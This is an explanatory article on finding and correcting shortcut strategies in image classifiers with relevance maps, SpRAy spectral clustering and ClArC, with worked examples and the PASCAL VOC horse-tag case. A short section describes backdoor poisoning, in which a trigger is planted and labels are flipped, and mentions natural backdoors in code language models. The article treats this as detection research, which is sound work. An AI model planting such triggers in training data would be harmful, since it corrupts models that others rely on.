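# Clustering relevance maps to find and correct shortcut strategies: Spectral Relevance Analysis and Class Artifact Compensation

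## Shortcuts, relevance maps and the scoring of corrections

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) and Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) are techniques for finding and correcting image classifiers that reach the right answer for a bad reason. An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that sorts pictures into classes such as "horse" or "car". Training adjusts the network's numerical weights until its answers match the labels that people have given to a large set of example pictures. The classifier can learn to use any regularity that helps match the labels, even one unrelated to the object. In one widely used photo collection, for instance, about a fifth of the horse pictures carry a source tag, and one classifier trained on the collection recognised horses mainly by that tag.

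*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced SpRAy, which computes an explanation for each prediction of interest and groups similar explanations for a person to inspect. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) added ClArC, which makes the classifier depend less on a feature found this way. It does this by acting on a direction inside the network that represents the feature, called a concept activation vector.

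### Shortcuts and why test accuracy hides them

A shortcut is a decision rule that predicts the label in the dataset without being a valid reason for it. For a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its performance dropped to random guessing when the shapes were moved, because it had learned to classify them by position. At least two other rules would have solved the original task equally well. The network could have judged by shape, as a person would, or counted white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

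The usual way of testing a classifier cannot separate them either. Developers normally shuffle a collection of labelled pictures, train on one part and test on the rest. Both parts then have the same quirks in about the same proportions, so a rule that exploits a quirk scores as well on the test part as it did in training. The test shows only that the rule carries over to more pictures from the same source. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that the same goes for the validation set, a third portion that developers use to choose between candidate models. A shortcut therefore survives model selection as well as the final test. Collecting more data in the same way does not solve the problem, since Geirhos and colleagues argue that even very large real-world datasets usually contain many opportunities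 for shortcuts.

The failure appears when the source of the pictures changes. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan. Since pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the classifier could make a reasonably good guess from the hospital alone.

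Researchers also call such behaviour a Clever Hans strategy, after a Berlin horse that became famous in the early 1900s for seeming to do sums. In 1907 it emerged that Hans was reading the examiner's body language. The literature does not clearly separate the terms *shortcut*, *spurious correlation* and *Clever Hans behaviour*, which is partly why *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) offers a taxonomy. A shortcut is a rule the classifier follows, and an artifact (some papers say confounder) is the feature that the rule uses, such as a tag, a border or a colour cast. Whether a feature counts as an artifact depends on what the classifier is for. Cows stand on grass more often than on beaches, and grass becomes an artifact only when somebody expects the classifier to recognise a cow on a beach. Anders and colleagues acknowledge that the line between an artifact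 and a harmless feature often depends on expectations and expert knowledge.

### Natural artifacts and planted backdoors

SpRAy and ClArC mainly target artifacts that got into the data by accident, whereas a backdoor is a feature that an attacker put there deliberately. Typically the attacker adds a small trigger pattern, such as a grey pixel at a fixed position, to training pictures from several classes and changes their labels to one target class. The trained network then predicts the target class whenever the trigger appears.

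Anders and colleagues illustrate the difference between a natural artifact and a backdoor with handwritten digits, some of which they coloured blue. In the natural artifact, blue appears on digits of only one class, and the labels are correct. A blue zero still has the shape of a zero, so the network can use both shape and colour to predict the label. In the backdoor, blue appears on digits of every class except the target, and all the blue digits are labelled as the target. Their shape is misleading and only their colour predicts the label, so the network learns to let colour override shape.

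A natural artifact is harder to detect than a backdoor because it affects the prediction less and is unexpected. A statistical test can pick out a seven relabelled as a zero, but a blue zero is correctly labelled. However, natural artifacts stay in the original training data, while a backdoor's poisoned images are usually no longer available by the time anyone examines the model. An investigator can therefore look for natural artifacts by running the model over its training set.

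After training, a planted backdoor and a shortcut learned from clean data can look much alike. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), a study of language models for program code, uses the term "natural backdoor" for triggers that a model learned from clean but biased data. Removing the statistically biased word from such a trigger weakened it far more than removing any other word. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) offers the hypothesis that vulnerabilities of this kind may cause a backdoor detector to flag a clean model by mistake. The distinction is therefore clearest when the training data are available and the labels can be checked.

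### Relevance maps

Accuracy only counts correct answers, so finding a shortcut requires some way to see what each answer was based on. A relevance map, or heatmap, gives every pixel of a picture a score for its contribution to one prediction. SpRAy makes its maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed for already trained classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. In their setup, a classifier outputs a number f(x) for a picture x, and a positive number means that the object is present. LRP splits this number into one share per pixel, where positive shares are evidence for the object and negative shares are evidence against it.

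A neural network computes its output in layers. Each neuron j takes the outputs, or activations, of the neurons i in the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products. Write z_ij for one such product, the amount that neuron i contributes to neuron j. LRP then works backwards. The output neuron starts with relevance f(x), and every neuron hands its relevance down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

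$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_i z_{ij}} R_j$$

The fraction is neuron i's share of the total input to neuron j. The outer sum adds up the relevance that i receives from all the neurons it feeds. For each neuron j the fractions add up to 1, so j passes on all of its relevance. The total relevance therefore stays the same from layer to layer, and the pixel scores add up to f(x). Anders and colleagues compare this conservation property to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits.

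A network with three pixels, two hidden neurons and one output illustrates the rule. Pixels 1 and 2 belong to the horse and each have a value of 1, while pixel 3 belongs to the source tag and has a value of 2. Hidden neuron A receives 2 from pixel 1 and 1 from pixel 2, so its activation is 3. Hidden neuron B receives −1 from pixel 2 and 4 from pixel 3, so its activation is also 3. The output neuron gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 2, and computes 3 + 6 = 9. In the backward pass, A gets a relevance of 3 and B gets 6, which they divide among the pixels as follows.

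| Pixel | Share from A (relevance 3) | Share from B (relevance 6) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (horse) | 2/3 × 3 = 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 (horse) | 1/3 × 3 = 1 | −1/3 × 6 = −2 | −1 |
| 3 (tag) | 0 | 4/3 × 6 = 8 | 8 |
| Sum | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The tag accounts for 8 of the 9 points, and a heatmap would show one bright spot in the corner of the picture. The relevances of A and B also form a small relevance map, for the hidden layer instead of the pixels.

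Conservation alone does not determine the map. Bach and colleagues stress that many ways of splitting f(x) satisfy it, including some meaningless ones. A common variant counts only positive contributions. In the example, it assigns the three pixels relevances of 2, 1 and 6, which again add up to 9, but pixel 2 now counts as evidence for the horse and the tag's lead is smaller. Lapuschkin and colleagues use several variants in one study and choose among them by type of model and by layer. Two maps of the same prediction can therefore differ only because they were made with different rules.

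The basic rule is also numerically unstable when a neuron's inputs nearly cancel. If a neuron receives 5 from one input and −4.9 from another, the sum is 0.1 and the fractions are 50 and −49, so two modest contributions get very large relevances of opposite sign. The usual remedy is to add a small number ε to the denominator. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) explains that this stops sums close to zero from inflating relevance. With ε = 0.1, the value the study uses, the fractions become 25 and −24.5. These add up to 0.5 instead of 1, so half of the neuron's relevance is lost. For a neuron with a sum of 3, the loss is only about 3%. This is why conservation is often approximate in practice.

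*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) proves that LRP's basic rule, without ε, gives each input its value times the slope of the output with respect to it, provided that the activation functions consist of straight-line pieces, as the popular ones do, and the calculation includes the neurons' constant (bias) terms. In the example, the slopes are 2, −1 and 4 and the pixel values are 1, 1 and 2, so the products are 2, −1 and 8, which match the LRP scores.

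A relevance map shows what the model used, and it takes a person who knows the subject to judge whether using it was right.

### Groups, and the two scores built on them

Once a person has judged a feature to be an artifact and someone has tried to correct the model, overall accuracy doesn't show whether the correction worked, for the same reason that it hid the shortcut. Checking the correction requires splitting the pictures into groups and scoring each one separately. With two classes, A and B, and one artifact that is either present (+) or absent (−), the groups are A−, A+, B− and B+. If the artifact usually accompanies class B, then A− and B+ are large. A+ and B− are the minority groups, which are rare in the training data and in which the shortcut leads to the wrong answer.

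Average group accuracy (AGA) is the plain mean of the four accuracies, and each group counts the same however few pictures it holds. Worst group accuracy (WGA) is the lowest of the four:

$$\text{AGA} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\text{acc}_{A^-} + \text{acc}_{A^+} + \text{acc}_{B^-} + \text{acc}_{B^+}\right)$$

$$\text{WGA} = \min\left(\text{acc}_{A^-}, \text{acc}_{A^+}, \text{acc}_{B^-}, \text{acc}_{B^+}\right)$$

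Suppose a set has 100 pictures, half from each class, and 98 of them obey the shortcut. A model that relies only on the artifact answers B whenever the artifact is present and A whenever it is absent.

| Group | Pictures | Model's answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A− | 49 | A | 100% |
| A+ | 1 | B | 0% |
| B− | 1 | A | 0% |
| B+ | 49 | B | 100% |

The model that uses only the artifact has an overall accuracy of 98%, an AGA of 50% and a WGA of 0%. Random guessing between two classes would also give an AGA of 50%, but its WGA would be 50% too. A model that ignored the artifact and classified 90% of every group correctly would score 90% on all three measures. A developer who compared only overall accuracy would reject this model in favour of the one that uses only the artifact.

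Real networks come close to this extreme. Delzer and Bender generated small images that each contain a red square. The brightness of the square determined the class, the brightness of the background was the artifact, and the shortcut held in 98% of the images. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on 800 of them. On the 200 validation images it reached 97.5% overall, an AGA of 49.7% and a WGA of 0%. These figures correspond to errors on all four images that broke the pattern and on one of the other 196. On a test set with four groups of equal size, accuracy fell to 51.1%. Yet the network had classified all its training images correctly, including the 16 exceptions. It had evidently memorised them, so high accuracy on minority groups in the training data does not show that a network avoids the shortcut.

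The gap can also appear when the shares are less lopsided. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. A network trained in the standard way reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group. On photographs of celebrities, with blond or dark hair as the class and gender as the correlated attribute, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

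The 97.3% is a weighted average rather than an AGA, because Sagawa and colleagues weighted each bird group by its share of the training set. Large groups dominate this kind of average, so it is well above the plain mean whenever the minority groups do badly. Results from different papers are comparable only if their averages use the same weights.

Both scores also need pictures in every group. In many natural cases the artifact never occurs in the other class, so one group is empty and testers have to make the missing pictures, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they put the source tag on a photograph of a car. Each picture also needs a label for whether the artifact is present, and Delzer and Bender remark that such labels are rarely available in practice.

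## How spectral relevance analysis groups heatmaps (2019)

SpRAy, the method of Lapuschkin and colleagues, automates the sorting of relevance maps. A person could instead read the map of every picture to work out which pictures contain an artifact and whether the model uses it. Reading a small sample is not enough because, as Delzer and Bender explain, some maps look valid even when the model relies on a shortcut, since those pictures do not contain the artifact. Testing the model's sensitivity to a suspected feature is quicker, but such tests only measure features somebody already expected, according to *Spectral Relevance Analysis*, a summary from Fraunhofer HHI, where some of the method's inventors work.

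### Shrinking the maps

Spectral relevance analysis is usually run on one class at a time. For PASCAL VOC 2007, the photo collection with the tagged horse pictures, Lapuschkin and colleagues analysed the test pictures of each of the 20 classes separately. They computed the maps with LRP and summed the relevance of each pixel's red, green and blue values to get one number per pixel.

They then shrank every map to a grid of 20 × 20 cells. Some models accept pictures of any size, and a cell-by-cell comparison needs maps of the same shape. Shrinking also cuts a map of 227 × 227 pixels, the input size of their neural network, from 51,529 scores to 400. According to Lapuschkin and colleagues, this speeds up the clustering considerably and makes the results more robust.

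Spectral relevance analysis shrinks the heatmaps by sum pooling, which adds up the scores in each cell. Since the pixel scores add up to the model's output, the cell scores do too. In the three-pixel example of the previous section, the horse pixels had relevances of 2 and −1 and the tag had 8. A cell that covered both horse pixels would get a score of 1, and the total would still be 9, but the pooled map would no longer show that one horse pixel counted against the horse.

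The cell size determines how closely two maps must match to count as similar. On the 20 × 20 grid, a cell is about 11 pixels wide, so a tag that is 30 pixels further right in one picture than in another falls into a different cell. On a 5 × 5 grid, the cells are about 45 pixels wide, so the two tags would often share a cell, but a tag and a hoof next to it might too. Lapuschkin and colleagues got the same qualitative results with grids of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 50 × 50. This suggests that the choice matters little for PASCAL VOC, but it could still matter for small or scattered artifacts. In medical scans, the grid can have a physical size. For the brain scans in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025), the researchers reduced both the scans and the heatmaps to a resolution of 2 mm before clustering.

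The clustering depends on the strength of the scores as well as their position. A picture with an output of 9 has a map three times as strong as one with an output of 3, so the clustering may separate the two even if their patterns are identical. Dividing each map by its largest score removes this difference. Lapuschkin and colleagues list normalising as a possible preprocessing step, along with downsizing and padding.

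### Linking each map to its neighbours

Spectral clustering works on a graph, which is a set of points joined by links. Here each point is a map, and similar maps have links between them. Lapuschkin and colleagues took their settings from the advice of von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*. For each map they found the k nearest neighbours, meaning the k other maps that differ least from it, and set

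$$w_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if map } j \text{ is among the } k \text{ nearest neighbours of map } i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The nearest-neighbour relation can be one-sided. An unusual map always has k nearest neighbours, but it may not be among the nearest neighbours of any of them. The method therefore sets both w_ij and w_ji to the larger of the two, which links two maps if either is among the other's k nearest neighbours. Every map then has at least k links.

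Lapuschkin and colleagues set k to log(n), where n is the number of maps. With natural logarithms, that is about 6 neighbours for a class with 300 pictures and about 8 for a class with 3,000. If k is too small, the graph breaks into fragments, and spectral clustering returns the fragments as clusters even if nothing meaningful separates them. *Randomized Near Neighbor Graphs, Giant Components, and Applications in Data Science* (2017) reports "catastrophic results" for this reason in an experiment with images of three handwritten digits. If k is too large, maps link to dissimilar ones, which blurs the boundary between strategies. The logarithm comes from theory about very large samples, and von Luxburg warns that it doesn't settle the choice for a finite dataset.

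The links can also have graded weights. Delzer and Bender describe a version that weights the link between neighbouring maps by exp(−distance² / 2σ²), where σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared their 0/1 links with a version based on the distances between neighbours and found highly similar results, with small differences in the eigenvalues described next.

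### What the eigenvalues measure

The next step turns the graph into a matrix. The degree d_i of a map is the sum of its link weights, and D is the matrix with the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With W as the matrix of the weights w_ij, the graph Laplacian and its normalised version are

$$L = D - W, \qquad L_{\text{sym}} = D^{-1/2} L\, D^{-1/2}$$

The purpose of L becomes clearer if every map i gets some number f_i. The Laplacian then satisfies

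$$f^{\top} L f = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{i,j} w_{ij} (f_i - f_j)^2$$

The right-hand side is small when linked maps have similar numbers. An eigenvector of L is a list of numbers that L scales by a single factor, called the eigenvalue. The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues vary least between linked maps.

Giving every map the same number makes every difference 0, so the smallest eigenvalue is always 0. If the graph has two separate pieces, giving 1 to every map in one piece and 0 to every map in the other also leaves no difference between linked maps, so a second eigenvalue is 0. Von Luxburg proves that, in general, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of separate pieces, for both L and its normalised version.

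Real heatmaps rarely form completely separate groups. A few links usually connect the groups, so some eigenvalues that would have been 0 become slightly positive. The eigengap, a jump between successive eigenvalues λ_i and λ_{i+1} after a run of small ones, then indicates the number of clusters. For example, a jump after the fourth eigenvalue indicates four clusters.

Lapuschkin and colleagues repeated one of von Luxburg's experiments to show how the gap between eigenvalues fades as groups overlap. They drew random numbers from four bell curves centred at 2, 4, 6 and 8. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the groups did not overlap and exactly four eigenvalues were 0. At 0.4, the four smallest eigenvalues were no longer all 0, but the gap after the fourth was still clear. At 0.8, the groups overlapped so much that no distinct gap remained. Von Luxburg remarks that even a person looking at such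 data would struggle to say how many groups there are.

Normalising the Laplacian makes eigenvalues comparable between classes. The eigenvalues of L grow with the number of links per map, which is higher in larger classes because k increases with n, whereas the eigenvalues of L_sym always lie between 0 and 2. Normalisation also guards against single-point clusters, which von Luxburg reports the unnormalised method can produce. She also reports that the normalised method's grouping converges as the sample grows. She slightly prefers another normalised version, D⁻¹L, which Delzer and Bender describe. It has the same eigenvalues as L_sym, so the eigengap is identical. The eigenvectors differ only where degrees differ. The problems she expects with L_sym involve points with very few links, which this graph does not have because every map has at least k links.

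### Six heatmaps

Suppose a class has six pictures. The model recognises three by a source tag in the corner and three by the horse. The similarity is 1 between two maps from the same trio, 0.1 between maps from different trios, and 0 between a map and itself. Each map then has a degree of 1 + 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 2.3.

Because all the degrees are equal, each eigenvalue of L_sym is the sum of weighted squared differences, divided by 2.3 times the sum of the squared f_i. Three kinds of list give all six eigenvalues.

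- Every map gets 1. No two maps differ, and the eigenvalue is 0.
- The tag maps get 1 and the horse maps get −1. Nine pairs run across the trios, and each contributes 0.1 × 2² = 0.4, which makes 3.6. The eigenvalue is 3.6 / (2.3 × 6) = 0.26.
- One tag map gets 1, another gets −1, and the remaining four maps get 0. The pair with opposite numbers contributes 4, their links to the third tag map contribute 2, and their six links to the horse maps contribute 0.6. The eigenvalue is 6.6 / (2.3 × 2) = 1.43. Each trio allows two independent lists of this kind, so the value occurs four times.

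The eigenvalues are therefore 0, 0.26, 1.43, 1.43, 1.43 and 1.43. By far the largest jump, from 0.26 to 1.43, comes after the second eigenvalue, which indicates two clusters.

The second eigenvalue, 0.26, is also the sum of two probabilities. If a walker hops from map to map, choosing each link with a probability proportional to its weight, the probability of hopping from a tag map to a horse map is 0.3 / 2.3, or 13%, and it is the same in the other direction. Von Luxburg proves that this sum is the normalised cut, which measures how strongly two groups are connected and penalises very small groups. In general, the second eigenvalue is a lower bound on the smallest possible normalised cut, and here the two are equal.

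The gap depends on how much the trios differ, as the following variations of the example show.

| Similarity across trios | Eigenvalues of L_sym | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, then 1.50 four times | after the second |
| 0.1 | 0, 0.26, then 1.43 four times | after the second |
| 1/3 | 0, 0.67, then 1.33 four times | equal after the first and the second |
| 0.5 | 0, 0.86, then 1.29 four times | after the first |

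At a similarity of 0.5 the maps still form two trios, but the largest gap now points to a single cluster.

The number of neighbours can have the same effect. With 0/1 links and k = 2, each map links only to the other two maps in its trio, so the graph has two separate pieces and the first two eigenvalues are 0. With k = 3 and the same maps, each map has to take its third neighbour from the other trio. If the six maps pair up one to one across the trios, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.67, 1, 1, 1.67 and 1.67, and the gap after the second is no longer the largest.

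### From eigenvectors to clusters

The eigenvalues give an estimate of the number of clusters, and the eigenvectors determine which cluster each map belongs to. The first few eigenvectors form the columns of a table, and each row gives the new coordinates of one map. In the example, the first two eigenvectors reduce each map from 400 cell scores to two coordinates. All three tag maps are at (0.41, 0.41), and all three horse maps are at (0.41, −0.41).

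Any simple clustering method can now separate the groups. The usual one is k-means, which places a chosen number of centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The number of centres comes from the eigengap, which doesn't always give a single answer. For the horse class, a Fisher vector model, an older type of classifier than neural networks, produced clear gaps after both the third and the fourth eigenvalue. Anders and colleagues call the number of clusters a critical decision in any clustering method.

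Lapuschkin and colleagues also plotted the maps in two dimensions with t-SNE, a technique that tries to keep similar items close together, though they do not count this as part of the analysis itself. They took the distances for t-SNE from W, the same matrix used for clustering, with a short distance between linked maps and a very long one between all others. The plots agreed well with the clusters, but this is weak evidence that the links were well chosen, because both methods start from the same links. Anders and colleagues instead gave t-SNE, or the similar method UMAP, the rows of the eigenvector table, which the 2019 analysis had not used.

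A person then inspects the groups. *Analyzing Machine Learning Classifiers and Datasets*, a guide to the ViRelAy program for browsing such results, gives an example with a Fisher vector model. The k-means labels are not very informative, and the user looks for small groups that stand apart in the t-SNE plot. The user selects several pictures from such a group in the horse class and sees that all of them contain a copyright notice. The pictures only suggest that the model relies on the notice, so the user opens the heatmaps, which show positive relevance on the notices and almost none on the horses.

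### Why heatmaps, and why spectral clustering

Lapuschkin and colleagues also clustered the horse pictures themselves, which is simpler because it needs neither a model nor LRP. They shrank the pictures to the same 20 × 20 size and applied the same clustering to them, to the maps of the Fisher vector model and to the maps of a neural network trained for the same task. Only the Fisher vector maps split into well-separated groups, among them the pictures with a source tag. For the pictures themselves, the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates one connected cloud, and the clusters within it followed the colours and composition of the scene. The neural network's maps also formed a single cloud.

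A tag covers so few pixels that it hardly affects the distance between two pictures, but it can carry most of the relevance in a map. The neural network is the more informative control because it was given the same pictures, tags included, and its maps did not split this way. The groups therefore reflected the Fisher vector model's use of the tags, not merely their presence. Lapuschkin and colleagues already knew about the tags from an earlier inspection by hand, so this comparison tests whether the method can recover a known shortcut.

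Clusters of the pictures themselves may be misleading. Among the aeroplane pictures, planes in a clear blue sky formed a distinct group. Clustering the neural network's relevance maps also separated some of the blue-sky pictures, but because the model was using the borders of the picture. Someone who clustered only the pictures would have learned that many planes fly in front of a blue sky, but nothing about the model.

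Lapuschkin and colleagues do not explain why they chose spectral clustering over a simpler method. Delzer and Bender suggest that it is well established, handles large and complex datasets, and can find non-convex clusters. K-means on the original maps assigns each map to the nearest average, which always divides the space into convex regions. For example, a tag might appear anywhere along the bottom edge of a picture and light up two neighbouring cells. Maps with tags one cell apart share a lit cell and are close together, but maps with tags at opposite ends share none and are as far from each other as from a map lit at the top. K-means would tend to split these maps into several clusters, while a nearest-neighbour graph can link them all if enough pictures have the tag in between.

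Spectral clustering also produces eigenvalues, which give some indication of whether the data contain clusters at all, whereas k-means divides the data into however many groups the user specifies. Neither method is guaranteed to find the best grouping. Spectral clustering approximates the best way to cut a graph into balanced groups with as little link weight between them as possible, because finding the exact answer is computationally intractable. Von Luxburg describes ladder-shaped graphs that the unnormalised version cuts lengthwise through many links, although a cut across the ladder would sever only two. She also warns that results can be quite sensitive to the choice of graph, and that the method "cannot serve as a 'black box algorithm'".

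### What the grouping can miss

SpRAy finds strategies that recur. With k = 6, every map has at least six links, so each separate piece of the graph contains at least seven maps. If only four pictures had nearly identical maps, each map could link to just three others in the group and would need at least three links outside it. The walker from the example would leave such a group at least half the time, so the group would be unlikely to produce a visible gap. Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy performs poorly when one group of pictures is extremely rare, which is also when a correction most needs the labels.

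Spectral relevance analysis can also miss a strategy that the model uses for nearly every picture in a class, because the heatmaps may then form a single cluster. A shortcut used on every bird picture would produce one homogeneous cloud, so the ViRelAy guide is too generous when it treats the bird class's single cloud as a sign that the classifier has learned a robust strategy. The Fisher vector model reacted strongly to empty background in the upper part of aeroplane pictures, and Lapuschkin and colleagues report that this was easier to see in the t-SNE drawing than in the eigenvalues. The lack of an eigengap is therefore not evidence of a valid strategy, and a person should also look at some maps from the main cloud.

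Pooled pixel maps also separate strategies mainly by where the relevance falls, which suits a tag in a fixed corner. However, one strategy can form several clusters if its location varies, and the horse tags did form one cluster in portrait pictures and another in landscape pictures. Two strategies that use the same area can also end up in one cluster. For example, a model might judge an animal by its outline or by a colour cast over the whole picture, and both could place relevance in the same cells. Delzer and Bender recommend clustering the relevance of a deeper layer in such cases, since different units there may respond to different concepts even when the concepts overlap in the picture. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that future work could apply a Fourier transform to the maps, which describes each map by its repeating patterns. The strengths of those patterns, without their phases,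 stay the same when a pattern shifts sideways and wraps around the edge.

As with a single map, a person has to judge whether a cluster reflects a shortcut, because the algorithm has no information about what a horse is. A small, well-separated cluster may just contain horses photographed from the front. Lapuschkin and colleagues call the method semi-automated for this reason. A cluster of maps focused on show-jumping hurdles is harder to judge than one focused on a source tag, because hurdles do appear with horses in real life, as grass does with cows.

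## What the first audits found in PASCAL VOC and Atari models (2016–2019)

Researchers found the source tag on the horse pictures by reading relevance maps one at a time, before spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) existed. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared a Fisher vector model with a neural network on PASCAL VOC 2007 and was presented at a computer vision conference in 2016. Its first author, Sebastian Bach, later published as Sebastian Lapuschkin and also led the 2019 work on SpRAy.

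### Two models that score alike on horses

A Fisher vector model describes many small patches of a greyscale version of the picture by the directions of their edges, instead of learning visual features layer by layer as a neural network does. It then summarises how these patches differ from 256 typical ones, both for the whole picture and for seven parts of it, and a linear classifier weighs the resulting numbers. Since each part has its own numbers, the classifier can give a pattern at the bottom a different weight from the same pattern at the top.

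The neural network was first trained on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection with 1,000 classes, and then on the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC. Bach and colleagues scored both models by average precision, which measures how consistently a model ranks pictures of a class above all others and reaches 100% when the ranking is perfect.

| Class | Fisher vector model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% |
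| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% |
| Aeroplane | 79.08% | 88.08% |
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% |
| Bird | 45.90% | 80.77% |
| Mean of all 20 classes | 59.99% | 72.12% |

The network scored about 12 points higher than the Fisher vector model on average but only about 1 point higher on horses. In heatmaps for a typical horse photograph, the network's relevance lay on the horse, while nearly all of the Fisher vector model's relevance lay on the tag in the bottom left corner. An average over many of the Fisher vector model's horse heatmaps showed the same concentration in that corner. The scores alone would have suggested that this model was weak on sheep and birds but sound on horses.

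The Fisher vector model recognised boats by the water below them. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that boats below the horizon counted as evidence against the class, because they hid part of the water. When they gave both models a picture of a shipwreck on land, the neural network still found evidence for a boat in the wreck's outline, while the Fisher vector model found strong evidence against a boat and predicted "aeroplane".

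### Removing the tag and pasting it onto a car

Lapuschkin and colleagues edited images to test whether the Fisher vector model relied on the tag, as its heatmaps suggested. When they removed the tag from a horse picture that the model had classified correctly, the model no longer recognised the horse and the relevance in the corner vanished. The neural network's output stayed virtually the same. They also placed a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector model classified this picture as a horse only when they added the tag, which rules out the meadow alone as the cause.

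To measure the tag's effect across the class, beyond these edits to individual pictures, Lapuschkin and colleagues split the horse test pictures into those with and without the tag. The Fisher vector model recognised a considerably larger share of the tagged pictures than of the untagged ones, while the network did about equally well on both.

Splitting the pictures by whether they contain a feature can mislead when features occur together. Both models also recognised a larger share of the pictures with show-jumping hurdles, which suggests that both used the hurdles. The heatmaps, however, indicate that only the Fisher vector model did. The network's relevance lay on the horse and the rider's knees. Its better results on hurdle pictures may instead come from the horse's shape, because horses that jump towards the camera make tall, narrow shapes, and the network recognised every picture in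 the group with the tallest shapes. Editing a picture gives stronger evidence than splitting the set because it changes only one feature.

Lapuschkin and colleagues give several reasons why only the Fisher vector model learned the tag. Dividing the picture into parts makes it easy for such a model to learn patterns that appear in a fixed position, and PASCAL VOC 2007 is small and not very diverse. The network had already learned related classes from ImageNet, such as "zebra" and "sorrel". This explanation is plausible, but the comparison cannot confirm it because the models differed in both design and training data.

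Pretraining on ImageNet does not reliably prevent shortcut learning either. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, trained an ImageNet-pretrained network on 1,470 PASCAL VOC 2007 pictures from five classes, of which only the horse class contained the tag. This network did learn to use the tag.

### Measuring relevance outside the object

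PASCAL VOC comes with a box drawn around each object, which makes it possible to measure how much a model uses the surroundings. Bach and colleagues defined the outside-inside relevance ratio as

$$\mu = \frac{\bar{R}_{\text{out}}}{\bar{R}_{\text{in}}}$$

μ is the average relevance of the pixels outside the box divided by the average inside it. The 2019 version counts only pixels with positive relevance. In the three-pixel example from the first section, the one horse pixel with positive relevance scored 2 and the tag scored 8, so μ is 4.

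The Fisher vector model generally had higher ratios than the network. It used the surroundings most for boats and aeroplanes, where water and sky are good predictors, and for chairs, dining tables, potted plants and sofas, which tend to appear together in indoor pictures. Its ratio was low for bicycles, cars and motorbikes, since a street does not help tell these apart. It was also low for sheep, although the model recognised them by the texture of the wool rather than their shape.

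The ratio is only a rough measure. A slanted aeroplane fills little of its box, so some of the sky counts as part of the object. More importantly, a class average can hide a strategy that a model uses on only some pictures. Aeroplanes were among the classes with the network's lowest ratios, and Bach and colleagues concluded that neural networks base their decisions on the object and ignore its context. Clustering later revealed a counterexample in the aeroplane class.

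### What clustering rediscovered

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues ran SpRAy on all 20 classes for both models and ranked the classes by their second eigenvalue. A value near 0 means that some group of heatmaps is almost separate from the rest, so an investigator can start with the classes that have the lowest values. For the Fisher vector model, horses came first and boats second, with a noticeable gap before cars in third. Bach and colleagues had already described problems with the horse and boat classes.

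The horse heatmaps formed four groups:

- pictures recognised by the horse and its rider
- portrait pictures recognised by the source tag
- landscape pictures recognised by the source tag
- pictures recognised by hurdles and other elements of show jumping

Lapuschkin and colleagues trace the tagged pictures to a single horse-themed image site. The ViRelAy guide, which examines the same kind of model, reports several outlier groups, each with its own copyright notice. In either case, anyone who inspected a few pictures from each group would have found the shortcut.

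The tag was already known, so the result matters mainly because comparing scores would have missed it. When Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the two models class by class, birds, dogs and sheep stood out for their large score differences, but horses, boats and aeroplanes, which had the most suspicious strategies, did not.

### What clustering found first

The new discovery concerned the neural network's aeroplane heatmaps, which had unusually large gaps between several of the smallest eigenvalues. In one small cluster, the images showed planes against a clear blue sky, and the relevance lay along the top and bottom edges.

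These edges came from preprocessing. The network accepts only square inputs, so Lapuschkin and colleagues scaled each picture to 256 pixels on its longer side, filled the missing area by repeating the border pixels, and cut out the central 227 × 227 pixels. A 4:3 landscape picture shrinks to 256 × 192 pixels and needs 32 rows of padding at the top and 32 at the bottom. About 35 of these 64 rows remain after the crop, so about 15% of the network's input is padding. For a plane in the sky, the padding is a smooth blue strip, and the network had learned to use such strips as evidence for an aeroplane.

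To check this, Lapuschkin and colleagues made the pictures square in five other ways and measured how the network's aeroplane score changed. They mirrored the picture at its edges, cropped it to a square, or filled the extra area with sky blue, a random uniform colour or random noise. Every alternative lowered the average score for aeroplane pictures, and noise lowered it most. Sky blue lowered it considerably less than random colours did, and raised it slightly in two example pictures.

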